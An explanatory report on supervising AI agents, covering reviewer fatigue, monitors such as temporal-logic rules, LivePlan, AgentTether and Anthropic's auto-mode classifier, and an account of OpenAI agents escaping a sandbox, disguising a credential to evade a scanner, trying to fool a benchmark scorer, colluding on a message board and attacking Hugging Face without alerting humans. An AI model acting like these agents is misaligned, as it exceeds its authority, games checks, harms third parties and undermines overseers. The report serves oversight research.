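Sampling is good at finding repeated mistakes and poor at finding single ones. If an agent makes the same mistake k times in the low-risk tier, the chance that a 5% sample includes at least one instance is:

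P(at least one in sample) = 1 − 0.95^k

If a person reviews a random 5% of an agent's actions, they have a 5% chance of seeing a mistake the agent makes once and about a 90% chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake it makes 45 times. This is a form of auditing, so the person reads about each action only after it has happened.

### Habituation and complacency

Reviewers often fail to recognise a departure when they see one, although these calculations assume that they will. Permission prompts readily cause habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated event. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

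Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users supervise poorly. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one prompt changed partway through a coding session to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

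Anthropic published this study when it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review was weak. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where losing a file would have had no consequences for them. That could explain a low overall rate. It doesn't explain as easily why the rate fell during a session, though testers may have become more eager to finish.

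A reviewer who sees fewer prompts can therefore stop more departures:

Share of departures stopped = share shown to the reviewer × share of those that the reviewer recognises

At the testers' rates, a tired reviewer who sees every departure stops 5% of them (1 × 0.05), while a fresh reviewer who sees only 80% stops about 14% (0.8 × 0.17). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, treating the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Too many requests can reduce safety, and an attacker could flood a reviewer with them. Even the risk tier in the example would produce 60 prompts an hour, taking one reviewer past the 50-prompt mark within the hour. Rotating reviewers might help if a break restores their attention, which the experiment didn't test.

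A related problem is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely when it has usually worked, even if it never prompts them for input. Research on this long predates AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to take over when the system fails. Later research found that people also tend to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves.

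In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with a coding agent. Each of 36 programmers completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the supplied checks caught in two more, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is sound. Time spent was a better guide, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

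A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but the effect may have faded after a single correct task. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### When people intervene usefully

Human approval seems to be largely a formality when a tired reviewer handles routine prompts. But Yan's participants who had to approve or refuse every action were clearly exercising judgment, since they refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and only 5.9% of the required ones. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to pick out one dangerous command in a much longer series of technical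 requests.

People also do better when they get a signal that a decision needs thought. Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended both on the controls participants had and on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for judgment. The biologist's graph of leg movements can reveal such a moment, but only to someone who knows what a walking fly should look like.

Skill at the task matters more than experience with AI agents. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Feedback may also have helped. The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after learning how their earlier solutions had done, though some of that improvement could be due to practice.

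There is evidence that people improve an agent's work in addition to catching its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own. But an agent can perform well on a task and still exceed its authority, as the completed runs in AuthorizationBench showed.

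The number of approvals is a poor measure of how well a person supervises an agent. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording how control passes between a person and an AI system during a task, including whether the person notices a problem and takes control back. By this measure, someone who delegates broadly but quickly takes back control when something goes wrong may be supervising better than someone who delegates little and never checks the agent's work. Taking back control works only if someone can still reverse the agent's action, so a person needs to decide beforehand on actions such as making a payment or publishing a secret.

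The supervisor also needs the time and authority to act. Microsoft lets an organisation choose whom its computer-using agent asks for confirmation or more information, but choosing someone doesn't give that person time to respond. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to repeat the work, and to treat reviewing as part of that person's job. In the example of the ten agents, the organisation would have to assign at least four full-time reviewers or reduce the number of actions that need review.

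## Can software detect a departure and step in?

A monitor is software that reads an agent's actions and raises an alarm or intervenes. Because it doesn't tire, it could do much of the reviewing that would otherwise need several people. The simplest monitors check each action against a list, and the most complex are AI models that read a whole run. Monitors with a broader scope can catch more, but their mistakes are harder to predict.

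### Fixed rules on single actions

Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" that uses fixed rules to decide most actions. It lets the agent read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits. Auto mode suspends any of the user's rules that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for commands, and Anthropic found that many of these permissions in effect allowed anything.

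Fixed rules can also forbid an action. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a file of written rules, which an agent can ignore, and with a gate, a program that blocks forbidden requests whatever the agent does. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one run it blocked a destructive request seven times while the agent tried every credential it had. With no gate and a neutral rules file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These counts are too small for reliable rates, but they suggest that a gate is worth having even when agents rarely attempt forbidden actions.

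A fixed rule can detect only what its author described. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an incident in which a scanner blocked a model from using a login credential, and the model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

Rules on single actions also don't account for what happened earlier in the run. Yue's agent was allowed to delete messages only after she approved the deletions, so a rule that always allowed or always blocked deletion would have been wrong.

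### Rules about the order of events

Computer scientists have long used linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, to check hardware and software. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, apply it to AI agents. Let d mean "the agent deletes" and a mean "the principal approves". "No deletion before approval" is then:

¬d W a

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The formula forbids any deletion (d) until there is an approval (a), and forbids deletion permanently if approval is never given. It is equivalent to (¬d U a) ∨ □¬d, where U is "until", ∨ is "or" and □ is "always". U alone would be too strict, because it would also require the principal to approve eventually.

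The monitor doesn't need to reread the run at each step. It rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy, a technique known as progression. An approval turns the formula into "true", a deletion without approval turns it into "false", and any other event leaves it unchanged. A three-step run like Yue's would go as follows:

| Step | Event | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
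|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists old messages | ¬d W a | Undecided |
| 2 | The agent proposes which to delete | ¬d W a | Undecided |
| 3 | The agent deletes them | False | Violated |

If Yue had approved before step 3, the rule would have become "true" and the deletion would have been fine. To save the messages, the monitor has to check step 3 before the agent carries it out.

This rule is too simple for a real inbox, since a single approval satisfies it for good and the agent could then delete anything. A stricter version gives each message m its own rule, ¬dₘ W aₘ. Another rule can handle an order to stop, written s:

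□(s → (¬d W a))

Under this rule, once the principal says stop, the agent may not delete anything until it gets a new approval. Compaction could not erase the rule, because the monitor stores it outside the model's context. But the monitor would still have to recognise "Do not do that" as an order to stop.

TRAC, a system by Alamdari and colleagues, leaves that kind of recognition to a language model, which labels the events, while ordinary code applies the formula. They prove that a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is always right if the labels are right. But some rules never produce a verdict. One of their examples is a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. The company could always pay later, so a monitor can't report a violation unless someone adds a deadline.

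Labelling events and applying a formula also worked better than asking a language model to judge the whole record. When Alamdari and colleagues tested both methods on records from a delivery-planning problem, a text-based cooking game and a simulated science laboratory, small labelling models combined with the formula found violations more accurately than the largest models did alone. Giving those large models the correct labels did not reliably help, so their main difficulty seems to have been tracking the order of events.

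In a further test, models had to judge whether one invented event had followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the two were about ten steps apart, and their answers became almost random at longer distances. The strongest models handled this simple rule, but their accuracy also fell with distance on a complex one. Newer models may do better, but code that applies a formula doesn't lose accuracy with distance.

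### Intervening before a violation

A monitor can also try to predict a violation. TRAC's predictive version generates several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps, without carrying any of them out, and checks each against the rules:

Predicted risk = continuations that break a rule ÷ all continuations generated

If 4 out of 10 continuations break a rule, the predicted risk is 40%. When the risk passes a set threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways. It can generate five alternative outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add what remains of the rule to the agent's prompt in plain language and tell the agent to double-check. Or it can replace the agent's output with one from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

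Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each environment. At least one intervention reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, and task performance did not fall significantly. No single intervention was best everywhere, so a deployer would have to test them on its own agent. The researchers chose models that could do the tasks but still broke rules fairly often, which left plenty of room for improvement.

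Prediction takes a lot of computation because ten continuations of three steps each add 30 steps for every real one. The predictions also leave out anything new that arrives from outside during those steps, so they can't show a departure that the next email will prompt.

### Monitoring the phases of a plan

Temporal rules require someone to write down each forbidden sequence. For familiar kinds of work, a monitor can instead look for general signs of trouble. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (August 2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues introduced LivePlan, which does this for SWE-agent, the bug-fixing program whose plan compliance they had measured earlier.

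Before each step takes effect, LivePlan uses ordinary code to add it to a record of the run and check for ten patterns. It blocks a step if the agent is stuck in a loop or is skipping an important phase, such as by submitting a patch it hasn't validated. It allows other steps but adds advice, for instance when the agent has stayed in one phase for more than seven steps in a row. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones. Because those averages are close, many successful runs probably exceed seven steps too, which is a reason to advise the agent rather than block it.

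The advice is either fixed text or written by a second language model, the advisor, which LivePlan consults at most once every five steps. LivePlan blocks up to five steps in a row and then lets the next one through so that the run doesn't stall. That is sensible for fixing bugs but would be wrong for enforcing limits on what an agent may do, because an agent that kept trying to delete a file would succeed on the sixth attempt.

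Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with SWE-agent alone and with three other ways of giving advice. The table shows the share of bugs fixed on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder test set than SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent alone | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| SAGE, which writes a new plan after a complete run and starts again | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
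| Monitor with set advice only | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Advisor every five steps, with no monitor | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

The largest gain over SWE-agent alone was 15.24 percentage points, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains ranged from 5.0 to 11.2 points.

Across the three models, LivePlan also failed on fewer of the bugs that SWE-agent alone had fixed, with 11 failures compared with 44 for the advisor that intervened every five steps. Some of these failures are chance, since the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. But Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked to diagnose a run also tends to find a problem. In one run, the agent had just opened the faulty code when the advisor wrongly reported that it had not found the fault, which led it to search for another five steps. LivePlan avoids much of this by using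 ordinary code to decide whether there is a problem before it consults a model.

LivePlan could not make the agents follow its advice. On SWE-bench Pro, patterns serious enough to block appeared in 55.6% of runs by SWE-agent alone and in 34.4% of completed runs with LivePlan. LivePlan also monitors an agent's progress but not whether its actions are authorized, so an unauthorized file edit will pass if the agent makes it in the right phase.

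### Scoring drift

Customer-service work often has no fixed phases. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) scores how far an agent's action strays from the purpose of its task. The system is designed for agents that have already failed once. It identifies where the failed run went wrong, gives the agent guidance for another attempt, and monitors that attempt.

To calculate the drift score, software converts the current purpose (the original goal plus the guidance) and the agent's action into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The less alike the two lists are, the higher the score. The threshold for a closer look depends on the action's risk: 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for most others and 0.55 for gathering information. For high-risk actions, another language model must confirm the drift before AgentTether intervenes.

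AgentTether also averages recent scores, so that a single exploratory step doesn't set it off. With its weight of 0.3 on the latest score:

Smoothed score = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × previous smoothed score

If the previous smoothed score was 0.30 and the latest action scores 0.60, the new smoothed score is 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39. That is over the threshold for a deletion but not for looking up a record.

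Zhao and colleagues designed AgentTether to avoid intervening too much. It waits between corrections, limits how often it repeats a reminder, and stops intervening once the agent has made all the required corrections. It checks a tool call after the tool has run but before the agent receives the result, so it can steer the next step but can't prevent a first wrongful deletion.

The model Qwen3.7-max at first failed 123 of 261 tasks in customer-service tests, and each repair method then had up to three more attempts. Retrying without guidance repaired 53 tasks, guidance after each failure repaired 74, and guidance with live monitoring repaired 85. Most of the benefit of monitoring came from long banking tasks, where adding it repaired 13 tasks that guidance alone did not but failed on 3 that guidance alone did repair. Monitoring made no significant difference in the retail or airline tasks.

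The banking result may reflect how quickly agents stray from instructions. Zhao and colleagues examined 173 repeat runs in which the agent received guidance only at the start. Almost all the agents followed it at first, but 29% had broken it at least once by step 5, and about half had by step 13. This supports repeating an important limit during a run.

A drift score would probably be low for an unauthorised action that closely serves the agent's purpose, such as searching the manager's mailbox. Commander's intent has the same weakness when it is given without explicit limits.

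### An AI model as the approver

Deciding whether a principal authorised an action requires interpreting the principal's words. Anthropic's auto mode leaves this to another Claude model, called a classifier, which decides whether the action may go ahead when fixed rules don't settle the case.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, a protection that the staff checking Kerviel's trades lacked. It removed the tool results because an attacker might have planted instructions in them.

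The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons at length. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, 52 real actions that went too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
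|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be optimistic, because the 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, which leaves out actions too subtle for anyone to notice.

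In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Under the law of agency, the test would be whether a reasonable agent could have read the request that way.

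*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope is not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of the 253 actions exceeded what the user had authorised, and auto mode missed 115 of them (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%). Fixed rules allowed some actions before they reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and miss rates depend heavily on how hard the cases are.

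Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After the changes, it missed 7% of the attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12%. In the experiment described earlier, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6%. However, Anthropic had chosen clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to catch than ambiguous ones. Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

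Sub-agents complicate this kind of review. A sub-agent receives its task from another agent as a user message, so everything it does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and can refuse it then. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, but only adds a warning.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Checking one action at a time can miss a departure made up of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI encountered this in 2026 when its staff tried an unreleased model it had trained to work alone for long periods.

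In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one took about an hour to find a weakness and get its results out.

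This clearly departed from the principal's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect a session. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. In the GitHub case, a monitor like this would have had up to an hour to detect the model's actions before anything became public.

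OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases in which the model misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The replay is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work better on failures like those OpenAI already knew about. But OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. The replays were also inexact, because the model's behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild the original environments perfectly. A replay without misconduct might be due to better training or to luck.

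The replay also could not test how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure, because OpenAI had designed them in response to these incidents. Apollo's work on auto mode was stronger in this respect because it included a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed.

OpenAI's severity ratings are debatable too. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to shut down on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

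According to a critique on the weblog thezvi, the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts rather than reduce its tendency to make them, and OpenAI never explained why its earlier monitoring had caught the incident only afterwards. OpenAI also retrained the model, so it was not relying on monitoring alone. But the replay doesn't show how much the tendency has weakened, because OpenAI reported what the safeguards caught and not how often the model tried.

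### How many alarms are genuine

A reviewer who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be genuine. That depends on the monitor's error rates and also on how common departures are, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 50 are departures. A monitor catches 80% of the departures and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions:

Genuine alarms = 50 × 0.80 = 40

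False alarms = 9,950 × 0.01 = 99.5

Share of alarms that are genuine = 40 ÷ (40 + 99.5) ≈ 29%

The monitor correctly passes 99% of harmless actions, but about seven in ten of its alarms are false because harmless actions are far more common than departures. The table shows how the share of false alarms changes when departures are rarer and when the calculation uses auto mode's published rates for ordinary and overreaching actions.

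| Monitor | Departures in 10,000 actions | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, with 1% false alarms | 50 | 40 | 99.5 | 29% |
| Catches 80%, with 1% false alarms | 5 | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Auto mode's quick filter alone | 50 | 46.7 | 845.8 | 5% |
| Auto mode with both stages | 50 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 51% |

Auto mode's second stage raises the share of genuine alarms from 5% to 51%, at the price of about five more missed departures.

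A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. A person who spends 20 seconds on each action could review the 140 alarms in the first example in about 47 minutes, but would need nearly 56 hours to review all 10,000 actions. However, dismissing mostly false alarms encourages the reviewer to get into the habit of approving everything, and the reviewer would never see the ten departures that the monitor missed.

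False alarms also add up over a long run. If each of 200 harmless actions has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, the chance is about 55%. A monitor that ended the run at every alarm would stop most harmless runs of this length.

### What to do after an alarm

Monitors can respond in several ways, and each has a different cost when the alarm is false.

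| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The action goes ahead, and a person reads about it later | The harm may already have happened |
| Remind | The agent receives the instruction again | The agent may not follow it |
| Pause and ask | The run waits for a person to decide | The person may be away, or may approve out of habit |
| Block | The agent can't take that action but carries on working | The agent may look for another way to the same result |
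| Stop | The run ends | Work may be left half done, and a false alarm costs the whole run |

The choice depends on how much harm an action could do. In the first example there are about 2.5 false alarms for every genuine one, so pausing is worthwhile if a pause after a genuine alarm prevents more than about 2.5 times the harm that a needless pause causes, assuming the person then decides correctly. Pausing would be worthwhile before deleting an inbox, but perhaps not before reading one file too many.

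Software can also undo an action if it has prepared for this in advance. In the experiments in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the software reverses a blocked command's changes and gives the agent the reason for the block. This works for files the software controls, but it would not have helped once other contestants had read the GitHub submission.

Software can also escalate its response. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason and tells the agent to find a safer way instead of working round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and hands over to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Repeated blocks are better evidence of a problem than a single one, although an agent that retries the same harmless action may set off the same false alarm three times. LivePlan instead lets the agent proceed after repeated blocks, because the worst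 likely result is a bad patch.

### Faults that the monitor shares with the agent

The main objection to AI supervisors is that they may share the faults of the agents they watch. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much different language models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. The risk is especially plausible with auto mode, where the classifier reviewing a Claude agent is also a Claude model. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from persuading it, but both may still misread the user's request in the same way.

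A good overall catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose that of the 50 departures in the earlier example, 30 are simple slips and 20 come from a misreading that the monitor tends to share. If the monitor catches 29 of the slips and 11 of the misreadings, its overall catch rate is 80%, but it has missed 9 of the 20 misreadings. If the agent's next tasks have vaguer instructions, which lead to more misreadings, the monitor's catch rate will fall.

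As a precaution, Zhao and colleagues had another company's model, from DeepSeek, diagnose the failures of the Qwen and GPT agents in AgentTether. But the 2025 study's finding about more capable models suggests that this protection may weaken as models improve.

Human reviewers may tend to miss the same dangerous commands that software misses. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%). They refused 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). The two rates should have been about the same if the mistakes were unrelated, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. A rested reviewer with time to think might do better.

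Checks that work from different evidence are a stronger safeguard. A gate that refuses all deletions can't misread a request to tidy up, because it doesn't read requests. Its rules may contain a mistake, but it is unlikely to be the same mistake the agent makes. Software could also compare the mail server's deletion records with the list of messages the user had approved for deletion. This depends on the records being reliable, but unlike a random sample, it covers every deletion.

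Human review is most useful when there are few decisions to review and a mistake would be serious. Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on.

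## What happened when a team of agents left its assigned task?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Its monitoring had raised alarms in the weeks before, but staff let the tests continue, and later resume.

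Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the attack and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and how they reasoned. METR is a research organisation that tests AI agents. A member of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked with its investigators.

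### What OpenAI had approved

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access. It could install software from an internal package server, which it shared with the other agents.

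From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness gave no route to the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem, while OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, and agents may have "solved" some impossible tasks by other means.

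### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded after hours of work that its task was impossible. It had noticed signs of other agents on the package server, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Others replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

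Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified weakness. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

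The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and other agents hoped that the company's private data would show how the scorer worked. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

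METR used software to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. An agent could give several reasons, and METR had no time to check the sorting carefully.

Most agents in the test never used the message board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack.

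### The chain of command among the agents

About ten hours after an agent posted the first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became the main coordinator of the effort to fool the scorer. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

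Agents that accepted this work often delegated parts of it to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received an assignment traceable to the coordinator. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. One agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later hesitated and tried to postpone its experiment, another agent urged it to honour its commitment.

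Agents that overstep usually do so while pursuing the user's goal. In this case, some agents gave up the task OpenAI had assigned them in order to help a group that OpenAI had not authorised.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and files. An agent could claim a job as its "owner", post HOLD to make others wait, VETO a proposal, or call STOP. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a backup but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It announced a countdown, received no veto, and uploaded the backup. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and didn't change the file.

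The rules often failed, though. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began cryptographically signing important messages to prove who had sent them, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

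No agent on the board had authority over any other, so none in this hierarchy could pass authority on. A military chain of command has the same form, but its authority starts with someone entitled to give it. One agent that had obtained a cloud service's credentials noted that there were no HOLDs and that nothing on the board prohibited using them. It treated its peers' silence as permission, although only OpenAI or the owner of the credentials could have given permission.

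The hierarchy was also loose. Only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample joined the attack because of an assignment or a division of labour. Other agents took over from the main coordinator of the earlier work to lead the attack, and METR identified eleven as the most important. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons METR couldn't establish. Activity fell sharply, but agents were still taking data from Hugging Face the next day, and another agent had begun to coordinate those that remained. Removing the leaders may only slow such a group, so a supervisor would have to end all the runs to stop it reliably.

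METR relied on AI models to read most of the records, and it warns that the models' summaries may exaggerate how coordinated the agents were.

### What the agents thought they were allowed to do

Many of the agents recognised that they had no authority to attack Hugging Face. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often acknowledged that their actions, or those of other agents, were not what OpenAI intended. It found none that decided the attack was a legitimate part of the task. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

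This departure is less forgivable than most of those in AuthorizationBench, where the agent had to infer the boundary from an everyday request. It also shows that stating a limit doesn't always work as well as it did in Qu's trials with coding agents. The ExploitGym instructions clearly restricted the method an agent could use. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, so it is less clear whether the instructions mentioned outside systems.

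The agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. METR was not allowed to investigate this.

One agent noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity, and declined to take part in the attack. A second agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it continued to use stolen credentials.

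Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One found that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered politely asking a dataset's owner for access. It asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first way into the company's servers.

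In about 1,300 records, METR found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none of those agents did so. One decided that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Others took their concerns to the message board, as if the group had the authority to deal with them.

A supervisor therefore can't count on agents to report one another, even when they recognise wrongdoing. A clear channel for reports might help, since some agents thought they had no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one.

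### What OpenAI's staff knew

Several people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem before the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date when OpenAI began training the persistent model, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

| Date | Signal | Who received it | Decision | Consequence |
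|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent uses an earlier message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI reports none | On 11 June, OpenAI starts training the persistent model while the board is still in use |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity | Responders, who link it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | Agents keep the administrator access to the package server that they gained on 26 June |
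| 4–6 July | The package server fails, and another alert follows | Incident responders | They take the server offline, block the known flaws and rebuild it | Cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, and agents start a new message board on 8 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | OpenAI, as one of its customers | OpenAI asks whether the attack affected its own data | The ExploitGym evaluation continues |
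| 19 July | The security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | Incident responders | They begin stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later | In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 20 July | Hugging Face says it has already revoked credentials that OpenAI found | Incident responders | They connect the two incidents and block the evaluation | OpenAI discloses its role on 21 July |

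OpenAI says little about the first warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI reports only that a team observed the message board and the forbidden internet access. It doesn't say how much the team understood or whom it told.

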